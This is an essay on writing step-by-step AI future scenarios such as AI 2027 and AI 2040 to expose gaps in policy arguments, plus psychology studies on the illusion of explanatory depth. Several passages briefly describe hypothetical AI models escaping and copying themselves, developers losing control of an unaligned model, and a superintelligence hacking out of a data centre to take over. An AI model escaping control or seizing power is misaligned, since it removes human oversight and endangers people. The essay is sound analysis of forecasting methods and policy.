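# Writing step-by-step AI scenarios to find gaps in abstract arguments

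## What a stepwise AI scenario is and why people write one

A stepwise scenario is an account of a possible future as an ordered chain of specific events, in which each event should follow plausibly from the one before. Researchers and policy analysts who study advanced artificial intelligence write such accounts because most argument on the subject is abstract, and an abstract claim is easy to agree with and hard to check. Take this one: rivalry between the United States and China will push companies to build powerful AI faster than they can secure it. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, a scenario that a small nonprofit published in 2025, contains much the same claim as a series of dated events:

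- Late 2025: OpenBrain, a fictional American company, builds the largest datacentres in the world and concentrates on AI that can speed up AI research.
- Early 2026: Its model Agent-1 makes OpenBrain's progress on algorithms 50 percent faster. The company's defences could not stop a determined foreign state.
- Mid-2026: China's leaders, whose best company is about six months behind, begin to merge the country's AI research. Chinese intelligence agencies plan to steal OpenBrain's weights, the files of learned numbers that make up a model.
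- January 2027: Agent-2 triples the pace of algorithmic progress. OpenBrain's safety team finds that the model might be able to escape and copy itself.
- February 2027: China steals Agent-2.

Readers can only accept or reject the one-sentence version, but the list gives them five points to dispute. They might doubt that AI would speed up research by half so soon, or that spies could get a file of several terabytes off a guarded server. Someone who accepted the abstract claim but finds the theft implausible has learned that they need either another route to the same conclusion or a weaker conclusion.

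A load-bearing step is one whose failure would change the conclusion the scenario is meant to support. In *AI 2027*, the research speed-up is load-bearing because it makes the weights worth stealing. With Agent-1, China could raise its own research speed by nearly 50 percent. The location of China's main datacentre is not load-bearing. The story puts it beside the Tianwan nuclear power plant, but any site with a good power supply would do. Scenarios seldom mark this difference in the text. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland do so in a footnote about the contract through which the Pentagon pays OpenBrain, where they say they had little confidence in that type of contract and picked it to be concrete.

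In discussions of these scenarios, alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals that its developers or users intend. Superintelligence is AI far better than the best humans at every intellectual task, and takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. The length of the takeoff affects what can happen in a scenario, since a legislature can pass a law in a year but hardly in a month. *AI 2027* fits most of the takeoff into a single year, though it calls a pace up to five times slower or faster plausible. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, reserves the term "discontinuous take-off" for a jump from half-automated AI research to superintelligence in under a month.

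### Forecast, recommendation, illustration

People use the same form for three purposes, and readers often mistake one for another.

A forecast describes what its writer expects. *AI 2027* is a forecast, and its foreword gives the goal as "predictive accuracy". A forecast is judged by what then happens, though this takes some care. Kokotajlo and Lifland explain that the story shows something like their mode, the most likely date for AI that matches humans in every area. Their medians, the dates by which they gave it even odds, ranged from 2028 to 2035. An uneventful 2027 would therefore be consistent with what they believed, despite the title. They later moved this point from a footnote to the foreword to prevent misunderstanding.

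Comparing a scenario with a rival forecast also helps. Kokotajlo fully expected his earlier scenario, *What 2026 looks like* (2021), to diverge from reality quickly. He challenged anyone who criticized him for this to produce their own story from 2021 that was as detailed as his and more accurate. That is a fair way to rank forecasters, though it will not persuade someone who thinks nobody should forecast in such detail. Scott Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that a reader who missed the date could take the 2021 scenario for "a somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history of the last four years". Alexander co-wrote *AI 2027*, so he is not a neutral judge.

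A recommendation describes what somebody ought to do and what would follow. Herman Kahn, the American strategist who made scenarios a planning tool, called this the normative approach. As he described it in *Choosing a Perspective on the Future*, the analyst first fixes a future to reach or avoid, such as total arms control, and then looks for a sequence of events that leads there. The AI Futures Project's second large scenario, *AI 2040*, takes this approach. In it, governments delay superintelligence until 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported its release in July 2026. The damaging objections to a recommendation are that the plan would turn out badly even if the people it advises followed it, or that it needs everyone else to act against their own interests. Under the rule given in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the American government in *AI 2040* is wise by "narrative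 fiat", but its rivals still have to behave believably. A small chance of adoption does not refute a recommendation, and the project itself puts that chance at only 3 to 15 percent for its plan, according to TIMEWELL's summary.

*AI 2027* itself shows how easily the standards slip. It has two endings. The first, in which the race continues, was written without aiming at any particular outcome. The second, a "slowdown" ending, starts from roughly the same premises but was written to reach a good result. *Thoughts on AI 2027*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit long pessimistic about superintelligence, criticizes the second ending for containing "a lot of wildly optimistic miracles". That would be a severe criticism of a forecast, but the response also acknowledges that the ending was an exercise in hope. For that purpose the miracles are useful, because they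 show where a good outcome still has no visible cause.

An illustration describes what could happen, with no claim that it will or should. Illustrations usually come in sets. In *AI Scenarios 2030*, the UK's Government Office for Science combines six uncertainties into five contrasting futures. It leaves out any action by the UK government so that officials can test policies against the scenarios, and it expects the real future to contain pieces of each. A good set is one in which each story is internally consistent and the stories together cover the cases a planner should consider.

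A future's inclusion in a set of scenarios does not mean that it is likely. The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* presents five futures, from a new AI winter to an intelligence explosion. The team began with nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI automates AI research, which give 2⁹ = 512 combinations. They discarded those they found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant and grouped the rest. One discarded combination had powerful, freely downloadable models and no large-scale misuse of them. The team left it out because misuse was of more interest to policymakers, not because they thought it unlikely. A reader who assumed that the five scenarios were the most likely ones would therefore be more pessimistic about open models than the team was.

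### Kahn's sequences and Shell's futures

Scenario writing is older than the worry about AI. Millett (2009), in *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios?*, traces its use in planning to the 1950s, when Kahn worked at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US Air Force. By writing out alternative paths to nuclear war with the Soviet Union, Kahn convinced the Air Force that different sequences of events could end very differently. Leo Rosten, one of Kahn's acquaintances in Hollywood film-making, suggested the name "scenario", according to strategy+business' *The man who saw the future*.

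In *The Use of Scenarios*, Kahn (1967) defined a scenario as an attempt to describe in some detail a hypothetical sequence of events that could plausibly lead to a given situation. His best argument for writing one is that analysts otherwise tend to skip the details. An abstract possibility could come about in countless ways, and because no one way seems especially worth studying, they study none of them, although working through even a few arbitrary cases would help. Kahn added that scenarios can serve as artificial case histories where real ones are scarce, as they were for nuclear war. There are no real case histories of superintelligence.

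Critics told Kahn that a scenario could stray so far from reality as to mislead. He replied that nobody could be sure of this about an unknown future, and that the criticism, where fair, applied to particular scenarios rather than to the method. This reply is a little too easy, since a method that regularly produced misleading scenarios would deserve some of the blame. He made a better point in passing about plausibility, which he valued but distrusted as a filter because many real sequences of events seem plausible only to people who know that they happened.

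Pierre Wack of Royal Dutch/Shell and Ian Wilson of General Electric brought Kahn's idea of scenarios into corporate planning. By Millett's account, they also changed the meaning of "scenario" from a path between the present and the future to one of several alternative end states, regardless of the steps that led there. Scenario planning in this sense prepares an organisation for a range of futures. In the words of the Harvard Business Review (2013), the Shell style "has never really been about predicting the future".

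Shell's most famous set, from September 1972, does not fit that description perfectly. Wack (1985), in *Scenarios*, recalled two families of stories. In the first, oil producers held back supply and the price rose steeply. In the second, enough oil somehow appeared, as most of Shell's managers took for granted it would. Wack's team wrote down what one version of this comfortable future would require, and named it the "three-miracles" scenario:

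1. Explorers had to strike it rich everywhere at once. Shell's own staff gave each oil province about a 30 percent chance of yielding the necessary reserves, and all of them together only a very small one.
2. Every major producing country had to drain its reserves at the consumers' convenience, including countries that could not usefully spend the money.
3. No war, accident or surge in demand could occur, because there would be no spare capacity to meet it.

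Despite the new definition, Wack worked here much as Kahn had. He took an outcome people believed in and asked what would have to happen first. Managers who had never questioned the business-as-usual view could now see what it depended on.

The results were mixed. Wack's team had placed the disruption in 1975, but it came in the autumn of 1973. That error would count against a forecast, though it hardly matters in an exercise meant to make people prepare. The bigger shortcoming was that, in the months after the presentations, no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres were acting on what they had heard, while the rest had only found it interesting.

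Wack refused to attach probabilities to his scenarios because numbers would make them look like the forecasts he wanted to displace. Millett, who had worked on more than a hundred scenario projects, disagreed. He argued that executives say they treat all scenarios equally but then drift towards the ones they like, and that making them assign a probability to each forces them to explain their reasoning and reveals hidden assumptions. The exploratory tradition has followers in AI too. *Scenario planning for AI x-risk*, from a programme at the research group Convergence Analysis, proposes judging strategies across several plausible futures, on the grounds that neither AI expertise nor forecasting methods give reliable predictions.

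### The AI Impacts vignettes

The *AI Vignettes Project* (2021), from the research group AI Impacts, lists as its first purpose checking that abstract views about the future of AI "have plausible concrete instantiations", especially the views that AI will cause human extinction and the proposals for avoiding it. Unlike a planner at Shell, who wanted to know which futures to prepare for, the vignette writers wanted to know whether a future that people already argued about could be told as a story at all.

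The project had four other aims. Its members hoped to build better intuitions by thinking scenarios through, to notice themes that recurred across stories, to cover more of the possibilities and so reduce bias, and to keep a collection that others could use. Someone wrote a draft, asked for comments on its realism, and revised it, repeating these steps until the criticisms died down. Kokotajlo (2021), in *Vignettes workshop*, invited people to an online session that June and gave examples of the criticism he had in mind. One was "Wouldn't the US government do something at that point?" Another was a request for more detail on why and how twenty nations in a story would promise each other not to build a certain kind of AI.

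*What 2026 looks like* came out of this workshop and includes one round of criticism and response. Kokotajlo wrote that by 2024 most Americans would get their news from Twitter, Reddit and similar sites, where AI-driven propaganda could reach them. Katja Grace, who organised the workshop with him, objected that a lot of Americans over forty rely on television, radio and print. Kokotajlo added a note conceding that he had probably exaggerated, but he left the sentence in place, and propaganda dominates his account of 2026.

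The loop has two limits that its designers partly acknowledged. First, they did not choose their scenarios systematically, so the collection cannot show which kinds of future are common among the plausible ones. Second, the stopping rule depends on the critics, whose comments may subside because the story has become sound, because they share the writer's blind spots, or because they are tired. As Kahn warned, a group that removes whatever sounds implausible may also remove the sort of thing that actually happens.

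### Whether detail exposes error or hides it

Defenders of the practice say that working out the details exposes errors. The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* describes a test called scenario scrutiny, which involves trying to write a plausible story in which a proposal makes the world better. Failure is a serious warning about the proposal, but success is much weaker evidence in its favor. The text compares this to a building contract, where a client can reasonably demand a blueprint from every bidder without owing any of them the job.

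Critics say that detail hides errors. A detailed future is easier to imagine than a vague one, and people tend to rate what they can easily imagine as more likely, even though every added event is one more thing that may not happen. Writers are as prone to this as readers, and can finish a scenario more confident than before but still confused about the parts they glossed over. The AI Futures Project concedes both dangers but argues that writing a scenario still removes more confusion than abstract argument does, and that outside reviewers can find what remains. It offers no measurements to support the first claim, and the second depends on whether reviewers can spot the weak steps.

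Kokotajlo's experience of writing *What 2026 looks like* in 2021 gives both defenders and critics of the method some support. He reported that writing it made it "painfully obvious how little I know about the future", which is what defenders promise. He also reported that at numerous points he found his own next step implausible, could think of nothing better, and moved on. The entries for 2022 to 2026 mostly present those steps in the same even present tense as the rest, so a reader has little way to tell which ones he doubted.

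## How writing step by step exposes gaps

Because Kokotajlo wrote his scenario in chronological order, he kept running into steps he did not believe. He had to finish 2024 before starting 2025, and 2025 had to follow from what he had written for 2024. Someone who argues only that AI will transform the economy by 2030 can skip the years in between.

### The procedure

The AI Futures Project and its members have described their method in several places. Their descriptions add up to roughly this procedure:

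1. Write the first period, starting from the present, as specific events with dates.
2. Treat that period as settled and ask what each actor would do next, including the companies, the governments, the public and the AI systems.
3. Check that nobody is passing up an obvious chance to further their own interests. If somebody is, put the reason into the story or change the story.
4. Write the next period, and repeat steps 2 and 3 until the story ends.
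5. Give the draft to outsiders, who look for steps they do not believe.
6. Revise the draft, or throw it away and begin again.

Step 2 is what statisticians call conditioning, because the writer looks for the most likely next event given everything already written. Kokotajlo gave an example to the journalist Jasmine Sun (2025), in *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)*. Once his 2021 story had large numbers of people talking to chatbots, he had to ask what the chatbots would say about their own feelings. Companies might train them to give dull, approved answers, and users would then demand more personality. He said he would not have thought of any of this without going year by year.

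Writing a scenario in chronological order also helps expose gaps. As Kokotajlo pointed out in *What 2026 looks like*, most authors work backwards from an ending, so they can choose each event because it leads there and never notice that nobody in the story has a reason to bring it about. The first ending of *AI 2027* was written in chronological order, but the hopeful second ending was not. Kokotajlo and Lifland report in *Footnotes* that the hopeful ending was harder to write because they had to reach a good outcome from a difficult situation. If an author keeps asking what would really happen next and the answers keep leading away from a good outcome, the author probably thinks that outcome is unlikely.

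For step 3, the AI Futures Project asks whether the world is "in equilibrium", meaning that every actor has already done whatever best serves its interests, given its constraints and what the others are doing. For example, in a private scenario that Kokotajlo wrote while working at OpenAI, one company had begun to pull ahead by using AI to do its research. He realised that the companies a few months behind would now benefit from regulation, so they would start warning about safety. Someone reasoning from the general rule that AI companies resist regulation would have missed this.

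A reader of the project's essay on scenario scrutiny objected that a check on incentives would mislead, because leaders such as Donald Trump act on ego or whim. The check does leave some room for this, since actors may fail to coordinate, lack information or overlook an option, as long as the writer states the reason. But whim is an awkward reason to allow because it can explain any move, so a writer who relies on it is no longer testing the story.

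### Two documented cases

*What 2026 looks like* took relatively little time to write. Kokotajlo seems to have written a first draft in a couple of hours at the AI Impacts workshop, and he guesses that expanding it took about two months at half time. He told Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, that he was guessing at a plausible continuation of each year and was not confident of every item.

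*AI 2027* took far more work. Kokotajlo and Lifland worked on it by themselves for a couple of months before Thomas Larsen, Jonas Vollmer and Romeo Dean joined them. According to the AI Futures Project, the team wrote the story period by period to the end, then scrapped it and wrote it again. When they reached the wildest part of 2027, they would stop to run tabletop exercises, discussion games in which people play the actors in an unfolding crisis, and then use ideas from the games in their writing. In December 2024 they finished the draft that became the published version and sent it out for comment. Scott Alexander rewrote the prose over the following months while the others dealt with the comments and the website.

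| | *What 2026 looks like* (August 2021) | *AI 2027* (April 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Writers | One | Five credited authors |
| Time | About two months, half-time | Five people, full-time, for more than half a year |
| Person-months | About 1 | More than 30 |
| Tabletop exercises | None reported | About 25 |
| Outside readers | Workshop participants | More than 100, including dozens of experts each in AI governance and technical work |
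| Complete restarts | None reported | One |

Elsewhere in the same interview, Kokotajlo said *AI 2027* took five people a full year, which would double the person-months. That total includes quantitative research and presentation, so not all of the time went into looking for gaps.

Workshop organisers have also shortened the procedure to fit into an afternoon. *[Your name]’s AGI scenario*, a template for such sessions, allows 35 minutes for the run-up to the first artificial general intelligence (AGI) and 40 minutes for what happens afterwards. AGI here means AI as skilled as the best humans at every cognitive task, and faster and cheaper. The template includes questions that a hurried writer might skip, such as how far behind the other actors are, who finds out about the AGI and how they react. At one of Kokotajlo's sessions, participants had three hours. The organisers then taped the printed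 scenarios along a wall, from the fastest to the slowest, so that two people could find the date at which their scenarios diverged.

Writing a scenario does not by itself make people careful. The AI Futures Project ran a contest for alternative scenarios and received about 15 entries, which Kokotajlo told Sun were mostly of very low quality. Two of them skipped the part that needed explaining. In one, life went on as normal until a superintelligence hacked its way out of a data centre and took over. In the other, a speech by the Pope led the world into something like global governance.

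### Six weaknesses in policy proposals

The AI Futures Project calls applying this procedure to a policy "scenario scrutiny." Its October 2025 essay on the subject lists six weaknesses the exercise can reveal: empty appeals to values, bad analogies, unexamined consequences, optimistic assumptions about incentives, inconsistencies, and missing the main problem.

Some proposals turn out to have too little detail to write as a scenario. The AI Futures Project gives the example of a call for democratic, multinational development of AGI. The proposer has to decide which countries join, who votes and on what before writing even one dated event, and may discover that they had no view beyond approving of democracy. Multinational development may still be a good idea, and the proposer can now work out the details.

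Others stop too early. Many American strategies aim to beat China to AGI, and the essay quotes the pseudonymous writer Gwern, who asks what the winner would do next. In Gwern's version, China responds with a crash programme and catches up within about a year. The United States could spend that year sabotaging Chinese projects, seeking a UN ban backed by air strikes, selling China a licence, or just enjoying rapid growth until the rival systems arrive. All of these count as winning the race, though they are very different futures.

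Optimistic assumptions are often about actors behaving better than their interests suggest. For example, countries that sign an AI safety agreement would otherwise be racing each other, so in a realistic story they look for ways to break out of it. Reviewers can test for other hidden optimism by changing one assumption at a time. They might suppose that alignment is much harder than expected, that a company's chief executive secretly wants to be a dictator, or that AGI comes late enough for China to build its own chip supply chain.

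A policy can also work as intended and still miss the main problem. The essay's example is legal liability, which would make AI developers pay for the harm they cause. The essay adds such a law to the *AI 2027* story at the point where OpenBrain's model Agent-4 has made research fifty times faster, nobody knows whether it is aligned, and the Chinese company DeepCent is two months behind. OpenBrain can continue and risk losing control of Agent-4, or shut it down and lose its lead to China. The threat of a lawsuit does little to change that choice, partly because there may be nobody left to sue if the worst happens.

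This last example shows only that liability fails in the world of *AI 2027*. Someone who mainly fears that criminals will misuse AI would test it in a different story, one in which the courts survive and damages are still a serious penalty. The project acknowledges this, and also that a modest policy need not solve the whole problem. For such policies, it suggests finding a story in which the policy changes the outcome, then asking how far the writer had to depart from their default expectations to get it.

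### A pause without the means to check it

The project found an inconsistency in its draft of what became *AI 2040*. It wanted the United States and China to agree to a pause before either reached the "superhuman coder" milestone, when AI can program better than the best engineers at an AI company.

On the day of signing, each government might prefer that both stop rather than both race, but it would be tempted to carry on in secret, and it would be in serious danger if it stopped while the other carried on. Neither can see what the other's data centres are doing. A government that follows its interests will therefore either refuse to sign or sign and cheat, and the story fails at step 3. Inspection technology would help by making cheating visible, but much of it did not exist, and no earlier step in the draft included its development.

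So the authors went back and added an "Operation Warp Speed for Verification", a crash programme named after the American effort to speed up COVID-19 vaccines. The AI Futures Project says this changed its current policy priorities as well as the story.

Adding dates showed that the proposal "The two countries should agree to a verified pause" leaves out the engineering work that verification requires. In the finished scenario, the deal comes in 2029. Astral Codex Ten estimates that the monitoring equipment is one to two years away, so someone has to start building it by 2027 or 2028, before a treaty can provide funding.

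The authors found a further limit when they worked out the inspections. They estimate that the two countries could trace 98.5 percent of existing AI chips, leaving 1.5 percent for a secret project. By their calculation, such a project would need more than a decade to give its owner a decisive advantage, so the plan has to achieve its aims within about that time. In *Additional research for Plan A*, however, written the day after the scenario's release, the AI Futures Project says its members had different intuitions about covert projects and remain quite uncertain.

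Specialists already knew about the original gap. In July, three months before the essay, Harack (2025) had argued in *Verification for International AI Governance* that early research and state action could make later agreements easier by lowering their costs and easing security concerns. The scenario writers found the gap themselves, though they could have read about it in that report. The exercise was still worth doing, because people who draw up a grand strategy are seldom specialists in everything it requires, and writing the story helped them see which report they needed.

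### Retraining displaced workers

The claim that workers displaced by AI will retrain rests on an analogy. Earlier machines destroyed some jobs and created others, and most people ended up richer, so governments should pay for courses as they have before. The AI Futures Project invites its readers to imagine instead that AI has automated all knowledge work, and to ask what happens next. For a single worker, with invented dates, the story might go like this:

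- Year 0: An AI system can do all of an accountant's work for less than her salary. Her firm dismisses her and most of her colleagues.
- Year 1: She begins a two-year course to become an electrician, since no robot can yet rewire a house. Many other former office workers do the same.
- Year 2: The AI company looks for new markets. Every wage that people still earn is money it could make by renting out machines, so it sets its AI researchers to work on robotics.
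- Year 3: She qualifies, along with far more electricians than there used to be. Pay has fallen and some of them cannot find work.
- Year 5: Robots can rewire a house.

She has had two years of work in return for two years of training. If the robots arrive in year 25 instead, she has had most of a career. The conclusion therefore depends on the time between the automation of office work and that of manual work. Retraining pays for her if that time is longer than the course plus the time she needs to earn back its cost, and if there are enough jobs. None of these quantities appears in the abstract claim.

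A defender could have her move into a different kind of work instead. The essay notes that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, expects the new jobs to be "very people-centric". A robot electrician would not replace someone whose customers pay for human company, so this version does not depend on the date in year 5. But it needs an estimate of how many such jobs there would be, and an explanation of where the customers would get their income after losing their own office jobs.

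The claim holds if AI takes over some occupations and leaves others alone for a long time, as earlier machines did. It fails if AI can learn a displaced worker's new job before the worker has made a living from it. *AI 2040* predicts that it will fail. In its scenario, only 8 percent of Americans have jobs by 2036–37, according to Luisa Rodriguez's interview with Kokotajlo, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026), and a citizens' dividend replaces lost wages. Astral Codex Ten reports that the dividend starts at $25,000 per person per year in 2033.

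Many economists would reject this scenario at a step long before year 5. *Additional research for Plan A* acknowledges that the mainstream view in economics is that growth will continue at about 3 percent a year, which is hard to reconcile with robots taking over manual work so quickly. Although writing the claim out cannot settle that dispute, it replaces an argument over whether this time is different with narrower questions about how fast robots will improve and how many jobs will remain.

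### Attacking a single step

Readers can also use a scenario's structure to criticise it. Max Harms did this in his response to *AI 2027*, which MIRI published. He went through the story period by period and said where he agreed. One of his main objections concerned the part set in late 2025, where the AI Futures Project imagined a single company, OpenBrain, three to nine months ahead of its rivals.

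Harms called a lead of three months or more "very wrong", arguing that companies just behind the leader benefit from what he called slipstream effects. Researchers change employers or talk at parties, companies publish results, and spies steal secrets. OpenAI had once been clearly in front and no longer was. In *AI 2027*, by contrast, the company with the best model uses it to speed up its research and so pulls further ahead. The disagreement was therefore about whether leaks close the gap faster than AI-assisted research widens it. For 2025 the evidence favours Harms. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) puts the gap between the top American companies at zero to two months. One of the scenario's co-authors had already conceded in the comments on MIRI's piece that the race was closer than they had realised, but maintained that a lead of a couple of months could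 return within a few years.

The importance of an objection depends on how it changes later events, and Harms traced the effects of his. In his version, rival agents are less than two months behind in January 2027. Companies keep releasing their best models to attract investors and staff, so none has a long secret lead. By August there is no clear front-runner, and China may be level or ahead because it has pooled its efforts while the American companies still distrust one another. Harms also expected that anyone could download an equivalent of Agent-1 for free within a few months, which would make its weights much less worth stealing.

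Harms nevertheless concluded that none of this changed the big picture, in which the race probably ends in catastrophe. If he is right, what *AI 2027* says about secrecy and theft depends on the assumption of a single leading company, but its main warning does not. The assumption would still matter a great deal to an official who concluded from the scenario that the government could control AI by controlling one company.

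Harms also argued that writers who always choose the most plausible next event produce a story that is too smooth, a problem that changing any single step can't fix. They seldom include wars, terrorist attacks, sudden tariffs or corporate scandals, because no particular one is likely at a given moment. Suppose ten independent shocks each have a 10 percent chance of happening during the story. The writer leaves out all of them because each is unlikely, but the chance that none happens is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent. Harms compared the result to the planning fallacy, people's habit of underestimating how long a project will take because they imagine it going to plan. Adding a particular war would make the story more typical of real history, but that war would probably not occur.

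A critic's alternative can be tested the same way. When the AI Futures Project announced *AI 2040*, one reader argued that limits on giant data centres would not be enough, since researchers might publish an algorithm efficient enough to run a dangerous AI on modest hardware. This reader wanted to restrict the spread of such research and to station American and Chinese officials in each other's laboratories. Another commenter asked what would hold the deal together after somebody found the algorithm, since both governments would know it and either could run it in secret. In response to this single question about the next step, the critic made a smaller claim than the original one, that the restrictions were mainly a way to gain time.

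### What a plausible story proves

In scenario scrutiny, failing to write a believable scenario in which a plan works counts more against the plan than succeeding counts in its favor. A good plan must have at least one believable way to work, but a plan that has one may also have several likelier routes to disaster that the writer did not write down. Even failure is not conclusive, since the writer may lack imagination or expertise.

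A plan can be risky even if someone can write a detailed story in which it succeeds. *AI 2040* tells such a story, but Kokotajlo told Rodriguez that he saw roughly a 15 percent chance of total catastrophe if the world adopted the plan. Friedman points out in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that *AI 2040* also gives the deal a roughly 48 percent chance of breaking down or losing much of its force in its first decade.

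Friedman also objects that a scenario can't stress-test a policy if it assumes the political transformation the policy depends on. He is right that the scenario leaves that transformation untested. The AI Futures Project likewise describes the adoption of its plan as a recommendation and the effects that follow as predictions. Readers can therefore use the story to judge whether China would keep to the deal, but they will learn little about whether an American president would offer one.

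### The costs

The project concedes that scenarios have other drawbacks besides overconfidence. A story follows one branch at a time, and writing that the United States nationalises AGI "with 38% probability" would be awkward. Debates can then get stuck on details that do not matter, though footnotes and supplements help. A busy policymaker can take in a list of principles at a glance but needs much longer to read a scenario, so the writer has to supply the list as well.

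The AI Futures Project thinks the biggest risk may be anchoring, in which a writer becomes so attached to one future that they choose policies to suit it. Even the writer's best guess may be unlikely to come true. In the discussion below MIRI's response, Harms said that *AI 2027* is a forecast, not a plan, and that good plans work across a wide variety of futures. The project's remedy is to write more scenarios, with different starting conditions and branch points. However, *AI 2040* took up most of the organisation's time for a year, and when it announced the scenario, it was unsure whether to begin another, since "these megaprojects take so much time".

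Policy advocates also have little incentive to write plans out step by step. Writing out their own plan gives critics a list of its faults, and the AI Futures Project observes that writing out a rival's plan takes a lot of effort for little rhetorical gain. This can make comparisons between plans unfair. Readers can see where *AI 2040* is weak, and *Additional research for Plan A* even names American domestic governance as a part its authors are especially uncertain about. Nobody has published a competing plan in nearly as much detail, so the alternatives may look sounder only because their advocates have not had to work out what would happen after the first year.

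## Experiments on whether explaining a mechanism reveals ignorance

Psychologists have asked people to rate how well they understand a zipper, a toilet or a carbon-trading scheme, explain it step by step, and then rate their understanding again. On average, the second rating is lower. These experiments come close to measuring whether writing a scenario clears up confusion, which the AI Futures Project has not measured.

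### Explaining a zipper

Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named this effect the illusion of explanatory depth in *The misunderstood limits of folk science* (2002). People think they understand how things work in more detail than they really do. Gaviria and Corredor (2024), in *Understanding, fast and shallow*, describe the original procedure:

1. Participants learned a seven-point scale from examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding.
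2. They rated their understanding of 48 items, such as how a can opener works.
3. They wrote a step-by-step explanation of four of the items, with a causal chain connecting the steps.
4. They answered a question that required them to understand the mechanism, and then read an expert's explanation.
5. They rated their understanding again.

In two of the original studies, the illusion was about half a standard deviation (Cohen's d = 0.49), a moderate effect. It was much weaker for other kinds of knowledge. People judged fairly well whether they could name capital cities, cook pasta or retell the plot of a film, so general overconfidence can't fully explain the illusion.

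The result for film plots matters here because a scenario also has a plot. In *Strength and Persistence of the Illusion of Explanatory Depth*, Wilson asked participants to "state precisely how each step causes the next step in one continuous chain", which is very nearly the instruction for writing a stepwise scenario. But a writer who says only that a treaty came after a crisis, without saying how the crisis produced it, is doing something closer to retelling a film's plot.

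The illusion probably arises partly because people confuse knowing how to use a thing with knowing how its parts work. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone pairing a phone with a speaker who asks, "How does this work?" and wants instructions rather than an explanation of short-range radio. Similarly, someone who knows what an arms treaty is for could mistakenly think they know how inspectors would enforce it.

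The drop in ratings is easy to reproduce. In *It doesn't matter if you are in charge of the trees*, Körner, Schütz and Petersen (2024) found the illusion for devices again in three preregistered studies with 607 participants in total. Other researchers have found it for historical and economic questions, which are closer to what an AI scenario covers. Expertise may not prevent the illusion. Gaviria and Corredor cite work in which graduates overestimated their ability to explain topics from their own field of study, but not everyday topics.

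What the drop means is less clear. Wilson had 69 students rate their understanding of twelve household devices and explain six of them. Across all twelve, the average rating fell from 4.12 to 3.40, but it fell further for the six devices the students had not explained than for the six they had. Perhaps failing to explain some devices made them humbler about the others. Some of the drop may also have little to do with explaining. Wilson describes an earlier experiment in which a control group only copied out an explanation, and their ratings fell too, though by less. She also notes that extreme first ratings tend to move towards the average when people rate again.

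People who write scenarios say that the exercise shows them which step is missing, such as the inspection technology in the draft of *AI 2040*. A rating from 1 to 7 can't show whether someone has found a missing step, because it records only how well they think they understand the whole device. A student whose rating drops from 4 to 3 may have found the exact part they can't explain, or may just feel less sure.

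Wilson found that ratings fell less when students thought they had given a larger share of the possible information, and when their explanations contained more causal links, which research assistants counted. This is partly reasonable, since someone who can describe more of the mechanism has less reason to lower their rating. But her definition of a link required only that one part act on another, not that the explanation be correct. A fluent writer with a wrong theory could therefore describe many links and lose little confidence.

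### Lower confidence without changed opinions

Fernbach, Rogers and colleagues (2013) applied the procedure to public policies instead of devices in *Political Extremism Is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding*. In their first experiment, 198 Americans rated their understanding of six policies, including sanctions on Iran and a cap-and-trade system for carbon emissions, and then explained how two of them work. After this, their average rating fell from 3.82 to 3.45 out of 7.

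The researchers also tested whether people's opinions became more moderate after explaining. They scored extremity from 0 to 3, as the distance between a person's position and the middle of the scale. Among the 87 people who gave their position before and after explaining, average extremity fell from 1.41 to 1.28. These people might have softened their answers only because they felt they ought to after a poor explanation, so the researchers asked the other 111 for their position only after explaining. Their average extremity was 1.19.

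A second experiment (112 people in the analysis) compared explaining a policy with listing reasons for one's position on it. Explaining moderated people's views, but listing reasons did not. In a third experiment, 92 people received a 20-cent bonus that they could keep or give to a campaign group. Among those who began with the strongest views, people who had explained the policy were less likely to donate than people who had listed reasons. Fernbach and colleagues suggested that people can base a reason on a value or on hearsay but need knowledge to explain a mechanism.

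The change in opinion was small, about an eighth of a point on a three-point scale, and later researchers could not reproduce it. Crawford and Ruscio (2021), in *Asking People to Explain Complex Policies Does Not Increase Political Moderation*, ran three preregistered replications, two of the second experiment (with 306 and 405 people) and one of the third (with 343). Participants again said that they understood the policies less well after explaining them, but their positions were no more moderate, and none of the key effects was statistically significant. These results weaken the support that the original finding would have given scenario writers, who also ask for mechanisms in place of arguments.

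A larger replication found the reverse. In *Puncturing the Knowledge Illusion Does Not Reduce Policy and Political Extremism*, Walker, Zhang and Cheng (2024) studied 5,139 people in Hong Kong in the aftermath of its political conflict. People took more extreme positions when they had explained their understanding of a policy. The replication used more controversial issues than the original study, which may account for some of the difference. If so, the same could happen to people who write about a race between the United States and China, which is also a controversial issue.

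*I know that I know nothing* (Voelkel, Brandt and Colombo, 2018) tested whether explaining three policies would make people less prejudiced against groups they disagreed with. In the main study, with 492 people, explaining lowered people's sense of how well they understood the policies, but it did not weaken the link between disagreement and prejudice. Of those who began explaining mechanisms, 41 percent did not finish the study, compared with 25 percent of those who only listed reasons. The people who found explaining hardest may have been the ones who left, in which case the final sample understates its effects. Published scenarios have a similar problem, because writers who get stuck partway through and give up don't publish theirs.

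Humiston (2023), in *Revealing the Illusion of Explanatory Depth Can Hinder Persuasion*, reproduced the drop in understanding with a much larger sample than earlier studies. She then tested whether discovering their ignorance made people more open to a persuasive argument. People who had first explained the policy at issue changed their position less than people who had not. If scenario writers react the same way, just after they finish a draft may be a bad time to show them objections, but that is when the AI Futures Project's procedure brings in outside readers.

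When people explain how something works, they reliably become less confident that they understand it, but there is little reason to think that their political opinions become more moderate.

How much this matters for scenarios depends on what the writer hopes to change. Support for a policy rests partly on values, so someone who can't explain how sanctions work may still want Iran punished for its nuclear programme. A scenario writer is usually asking a narrower question, such as whether a pause would last a year, and these experiments did not test whether people revise their beliefs about such questions. But scrutinising a scenario is meant to improve the proposal, so the proposer has to act on any gaps, which may be harder than noticing them.

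### Listing the parts of a task and imagining failure

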